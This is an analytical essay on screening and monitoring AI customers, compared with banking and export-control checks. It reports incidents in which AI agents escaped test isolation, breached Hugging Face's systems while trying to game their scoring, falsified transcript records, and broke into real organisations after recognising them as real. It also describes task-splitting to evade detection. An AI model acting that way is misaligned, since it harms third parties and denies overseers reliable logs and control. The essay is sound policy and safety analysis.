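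The antitrust authorities don't seem eager to create an exemption. In September 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning established companies trying to keep rivals out. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief took a softer line and invited AI companies to bring their concerns to him. Official guidance would not stop private lawsuits, though courts may find it persuasive. Also that September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown in AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). It suggests that a builder who was refused as a customer might find a lawyer to take the case, although this lawsuit isn't about refused customers.

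There are several proposals for changing the law:

- Egan and Heim asked in 2023 for antitrust guidance that would let cloud companies share information about risky customers.
- *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests an antitrust exemption for safety information, modelled on the one in the 2015 cyber law.
- *AI Integrity* (2026) wants a sharing centre for AI developers, data centre operators and national security agencies, with explicit legal protection. It argues that the Forum's scheme suffers from having neither government participation nor such protection.
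- Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

One such bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, reached the Senate on 23 July 2026, according to AIP (2026). It would create an affirmative defence, so companies could still be sued but would win if they showed they had cooperated in good faith and only on a covered security risk. The summary from Senator Schiff's office (2026) lists theft, distillation and weaponisation of American models among those risks. The gang's conduct might count as weaponisation, but a haulage company's attempt to get a price list almost certainly would not.

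Even with a legal exemption, a shared list would need a right of appeal. Anthropic has reversed some bans on appeal, and under a shared list each of them could have locked a customer out of every participating developer. A company on BIS's Entity List can ask the government committee that decides listings to remove it, but no outside body would hear the network-testing firm's case against a group of developers. If the refusal were based on a confidential report, as it may be at a bank, the firm might never learn what it had to disprove.

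The shared list therefore ranks last. A more modest version could work sooner. Developers would exchange attack signatures and payment details linked to proven abuse, and each would decide for itself whom to serve. Mondaq likewise advises companies to keep their decisions independent. Sharing these details would still have caught the gang's next account if it paid with the same card, and a firm that one developer refused by mistake could go to another.

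## Where the comparisons fail

Most of the features in that ranking assume that trouble starts with a customer who lies or makes a mistake. Banks and exporters can usually assume this because money and machine tools do nothing until somebody uses them, but an AI agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. Agents differ from bank accounts and shipments in other ways that weaken customer checks, although developers have one large advantage over exporters.

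### Harm without a bad customer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to see their full capabilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but on 8 July they got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

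Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Many agents on the board had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the test's scoring software. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators took no payment, but they studied only about a week of activity, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

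A customer check would not have prevented this, because there was no customer. Even if OpenAI had been renting another company's model, it would have passed the check because it is a real business with known owners and a legitimate reason to test cyber capabilities.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model broke into real systems, at three organisations in all. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

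- In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It continued even after its recorded reasoning identified the company as real.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems.
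- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

These were the developers' own tests, so they may be weak evidence of how agents fail once customers are using them. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's ordinary set-up for coding agents cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its previous level.

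Those claims are plausible, but they come from the companies whose tests went wrong. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly concludes that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, though the risk is no longer hypothetical. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Some of these incidents, such as those involving faked results, were not attacks.

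The network-testing firm may also have less protection than an ordinary customer, because some of the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic describe might not apply to its agent if the firm had vetted access. A list of approved networks would still help, since it works whether the customer, the firm or the agent is at fault. But OpenAI's agents got around their network controls, so the firm should enforce the list with equipment that the agent cannot alter.

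### An end use that changes with an instruction

The Dubai workshop would need new drawings and materials to switch its machine tool from airliner parts to missile parts, but a user can switch a general-purpose agent to a new task with a one-sentence instruction. Suppose an accountancy practice signs up for an office agent and declares that it will use the agent to reconcile invoices. A month later, a partner asks the agent to chase late payers, and then to find out everything it can about the staff of a rival firm. The declaration was true at sign-up but no longer describes how the practice uses the agent.

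The agent's conduct can also change while the customer's purpose stays the same. Mythos 5's only task throughout its test was to retrieve a hidden piece of information. To publish its package it needed an account, which required an e-mail address, and the e-mail provider required a telephone number. The model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number before it found a free e-mail provider that did not require one. Throughout the test, the customer could have truthfully stated that it was running a security exercise on fictional systems.

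Asking for a new statement with every instruction would be unworkable. If each of the firm's 300 customers gave its agent 50 instructions a day, the firm would receive 15,000 statements daily.

Existing rules also allow for changes in purpose. Banks ask questions when payments depart from an account's stated purpose, and buyers of controlled goods promise to report changes. A model developer could borrow this approach. It would suit the network-testing agent, because an attempt to reach an unapproved network would clearly depart from the agent's stated purpose.

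It suits the accountancy practice much less well, because almost any request could pass as office work. Limits on what the agent can access would be more useful there. The practice could choose which mailboxes the agent can read and how much money it can spend, and those limits would apply whatever the partner asked for.

### Requests that look the same

Export controls avoid some hard judgements by listing items according to measurable properties, such as the precision of a machine tool, and cash-reporting rules use a fixed dollar threshold. AI misuse has few such measurable criteria. In the Cato Institute's example, the hospital's consent distinguishes its testers from the ransomware gang, but that consent doesn't appear in the prompt.

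A model can misjudge its situation even when it has much more information than a single prompt provides. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections and the systems showed the year as 2026. Software that screens one request at a time has less evidence about whether a target is real or who has agreed to the test.

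Misuse is much easier to detect when several requests are examined together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. One variation could be curiosity, but 300 in an afternoon would be hard to explain. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only across many requests. The developer or the firm can also look for evidence outside the conversation, for instance by phoning the hospital.

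It is hard to check the purpose of research on software that anyone can download. Researchers can look for flaws in a copy on their own computers without asking permission, so no owner can confirm that the work is authorized. Legitimate and malicious work may look the same until the researcher either warns the software's maker or uses the flaw against somebody. A gatekeeper therefore has little evidence beyond the researcher's track record, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

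### Split tasks and substitute models

An attacker can divide a job into parts that each look unremarkable, much as a depositor splits up cash payments to avoid a report. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 requests, and the attacker spreads them evenly across ten accounts at each of four developers, so that each account sends 25. A developer that managed to link all ten accounts on its own service would still see only a quarter of the job.

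Some attackers already work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

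Identity checks make it harder to split work across accounts, because 40 accounts might require 40 convincing sets of documents. Developers can also connect accounts through payment details and timing, as Anthropic did with the fraudulent accounts it attributed to Chinese competitors. But this requires a lot of linked data, and no developer routinely has its competitors' records.

An attacker can avoid the developers' checks altogether by using an open-weight model. The cost of doing so depends on how far these models lag behind the best closed ones:

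- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. This is on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months.
- In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published results for cyber tasks alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

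These estimates date from the middle of the year, and newer models may have changed the gap. According to The Decoder's article on the AISI results, open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. Users can easily bypass these models' safeguards.

Open-weight models can lag further behind on the hardest tasks than they do on average. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it helped with offensive cyber work without refusing, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the most difficult levels of a test on flaws in the Chrome browser. Switching to an open-weight model would therefore make little difference to a gang that relies on weak passwords, but it would greatly hinder a group that needs a new way into a browser.

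For most capabilities, a developer's checks on its customers give defenders a few months to prepare. That could be enough for a software maker to use the newest model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers get a comparable one. A few months is much less useful to a hospital that takes years to replace old equipment. Once a capability is freely available in an open-weight model, checking customers before giving them access to it mostly inconveniences honest ones.

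### Seconds against days and years

Both models are slow compared with an AI agent. A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report, and an export officer may visit a workshop months after the machine arrives, if at all. An agent that acts every five seconds completes 720 actions in an hour. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on all 15 systems in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it. Anthropic learned of it from a review that began on 23 July.

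The attack on Hugging Face also grew quickly. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers and another had reproduced it, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

However, software can respond at the same speed. A developer's filter can refuse a request before the agent acts on it, much as a bank can screen a payment against a sanctions list before sending the money. For its own research, OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If the alert is about a serious problem, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't.

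An hour is still a long time for an agent, but serious intrusions often take days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim already knowing the details of the breach, so it is weaker evidence than a successful detection.

Slow reports would still help investigators find whoever was responsible and link related attacks. If an operation targets 50 organisations, even a slow public office might be able to protect some of the later victims. Inspections years later would achieve less, because the firm might have replaced its model and most of its code by then.

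### False alarms when offenders are rare

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are malicious. Its monitoring detects 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 malicious customers and 9,999 innocent ones, so only about one alert in 106 will concern a malicious customer. If an analyst spends half an hour on each alert, reviewing them all will take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years.

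In general, if *p* is the proportion of customers who are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of alerts that are correct is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When offenders are rare, *p* is tiny and the false alarms dominate. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Correct alerts | False alerts | Proportion correct | Offenders missed |
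|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |
| Detection rises to 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 1 |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 5 |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 5 |
| 1,000 customers are malicious | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 50 |
| A second, independent check of everyone flagged, with the same error rates | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| Monitoring covers only the 10,000 riskiest customers, including 80 offenders | 76 | 99 | 43% | 24 |

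Better detection barely changes the proportion of alerts that are correct. Reducing false alarms raises it far more, and so does adding a second check, but only if that check makes different mistakes from the first. Two programs that read the same prompts would probably be wrong about the same customers. Phoning the network's owner would be a much more independent check. Monitoring only risky customers also raises the proportion considerably, but in this example the developer would miss 24 offenders instead of five, including 20 in the group it no longer monitors.

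Continuous monitoring can make the problem worse. If each honest customer had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every day, about 26%, or some 260,000 customers, would have at least one within 30 days. Real alarms would not be independent, because the same unusual businesses would set them off repeatedly. Fewer customers would be affected, but most of the burden would fall on security researchers and others whose honest work looks suspicious.

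The best defence of monitoring is that a developer can respond to an alert with something milder than a ban or a report to the government. If the first response is a two-minute question, 9,999 false alarms would take up about 333 hours of honest customers' time in total, which is far less harmful than closing their accounts. The developer can reserve harsher measures for customers who also fail a second check. But a law that punished developers only for missing offenders would push them towards filing reports defensively, as happens in banking.

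Offenders may also be more common than one in 10,000. Anthropic has banned millions of accounts, which suggests that misuse of some kind is frequent, although many of those bans may be for spam or fake accounts. Serious attackers are probably much rarer, so the calculation matters most for the harms of greatest concern to governments.

### What a developer can see and stop

A manufacturer in Ohio cannot switch off a machine tool it has sold to a buyer in Dubai, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visits only a small fraction of buyers. A developer that hosts its own model has much more control over how customers use it. The agent has to call the model for each new decision, so in a run with 500 model calls, the developer can refuse at any of them. The developer can also suspend the account of a customer who misuses the model, and that customer has no copy to keep using.

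The review can happen before the agent acts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an optional mode in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it tested from the Hugging Face incident. Export control has nothing like this. The nearest equivalent is a bank holding a payment while it asks the customer for an explanation.

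But the power to stop an agent does little good if nobody uses it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents on its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the package service, and they took the service offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

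OpenAI had full control over these agents and would have lost no revenue by stopping them. If the agents were working for a paying customer, a developer would have a commercial reason to hesitate. It would also have a better excuse, because stopping them might interrupt legitimate work.

The developer's view can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one it had run. All the cases they saw were small. The agents were trying to fool the test's scoring software, but the same technique would mislead human investigators. Logs are therefore more reliable if they come from a system outside the agent's control.

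Stopping the model does not undo what it has already done. Anthropic could have ended Mythos 5's run at any moment, but the package would have stayed online until the registry removed it. Programs that an agent has installed on someone else's computer may keep running after the developer closes the account.

### Limits set by privacy terms

Business customers often demand zero data retention, which means a developer deletes prompts and outputs after processing them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems still examine each request, but only one at a time. They can block an obviously dangerous prompt, but they have no stored history to search for a job split into harmless-looking pieces.

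From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including for customers whose data it had previously not retained. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company expected the policy to be unpopular and to pose risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and released an early version in late November. Eligible customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, and automated software scans it for patterns of misuse.

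When the software finds something, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert, but its staff cannot see the underlying conversations. OpenAI has been testing a similar system, in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert and can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer may share more information if it wants to appeal.

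These designs make monitoring less intrusive and should work well when the customer is honest. The network-testing firm, for example, would want to know at once if a thief had stolen one of its passwords. They work badly when the customer is the offender. A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, but Anthropic's system would give a dishonest firm a detailed warning that it had attracted attention. Much then depends on how carefully Anthropic selects eligible customers and on what it does with an alert it cannot investigate.

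Developers may soon see even less. Metz reports that OpenAI is in the early stages of testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. A developer could still identify the customer, measure its usage and close its account, but would have to rely on automated checks built into the hidden system to know what the customer was doing.

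### Limits set by other companies' clouds

A developer loses part of its advantage in spotting bad customers when it sells through another company's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates Anthropic's new safeguards and the data stays within the provider's environment, according to Help Net Security. Amazon and Google are therefore better placed than Anthropic to notice a bad customer on those services.

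They also have some power to act. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated software that looks for harmful content and recurring behaviour. If AWS suspects a violation, it can e-mail the account holder for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer that does not respond or will not comply with the rules. Under an earlier version of the page, AWS could give model developers the resulting scores, but not the prompts. By August 2026, AWS had changed the page to say that it may store or review prompts and outputs in limited circumstances.

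The network-testing firm could buy the same model directly from Anthropic, through Amazon and through Google. Each company might then have records of only part of the firm's activity, and an attacker posing as such a firm could divide a job among the three without changing models. To combine those records, the companies would have to share customer data that they largely keep separate under their current terms.
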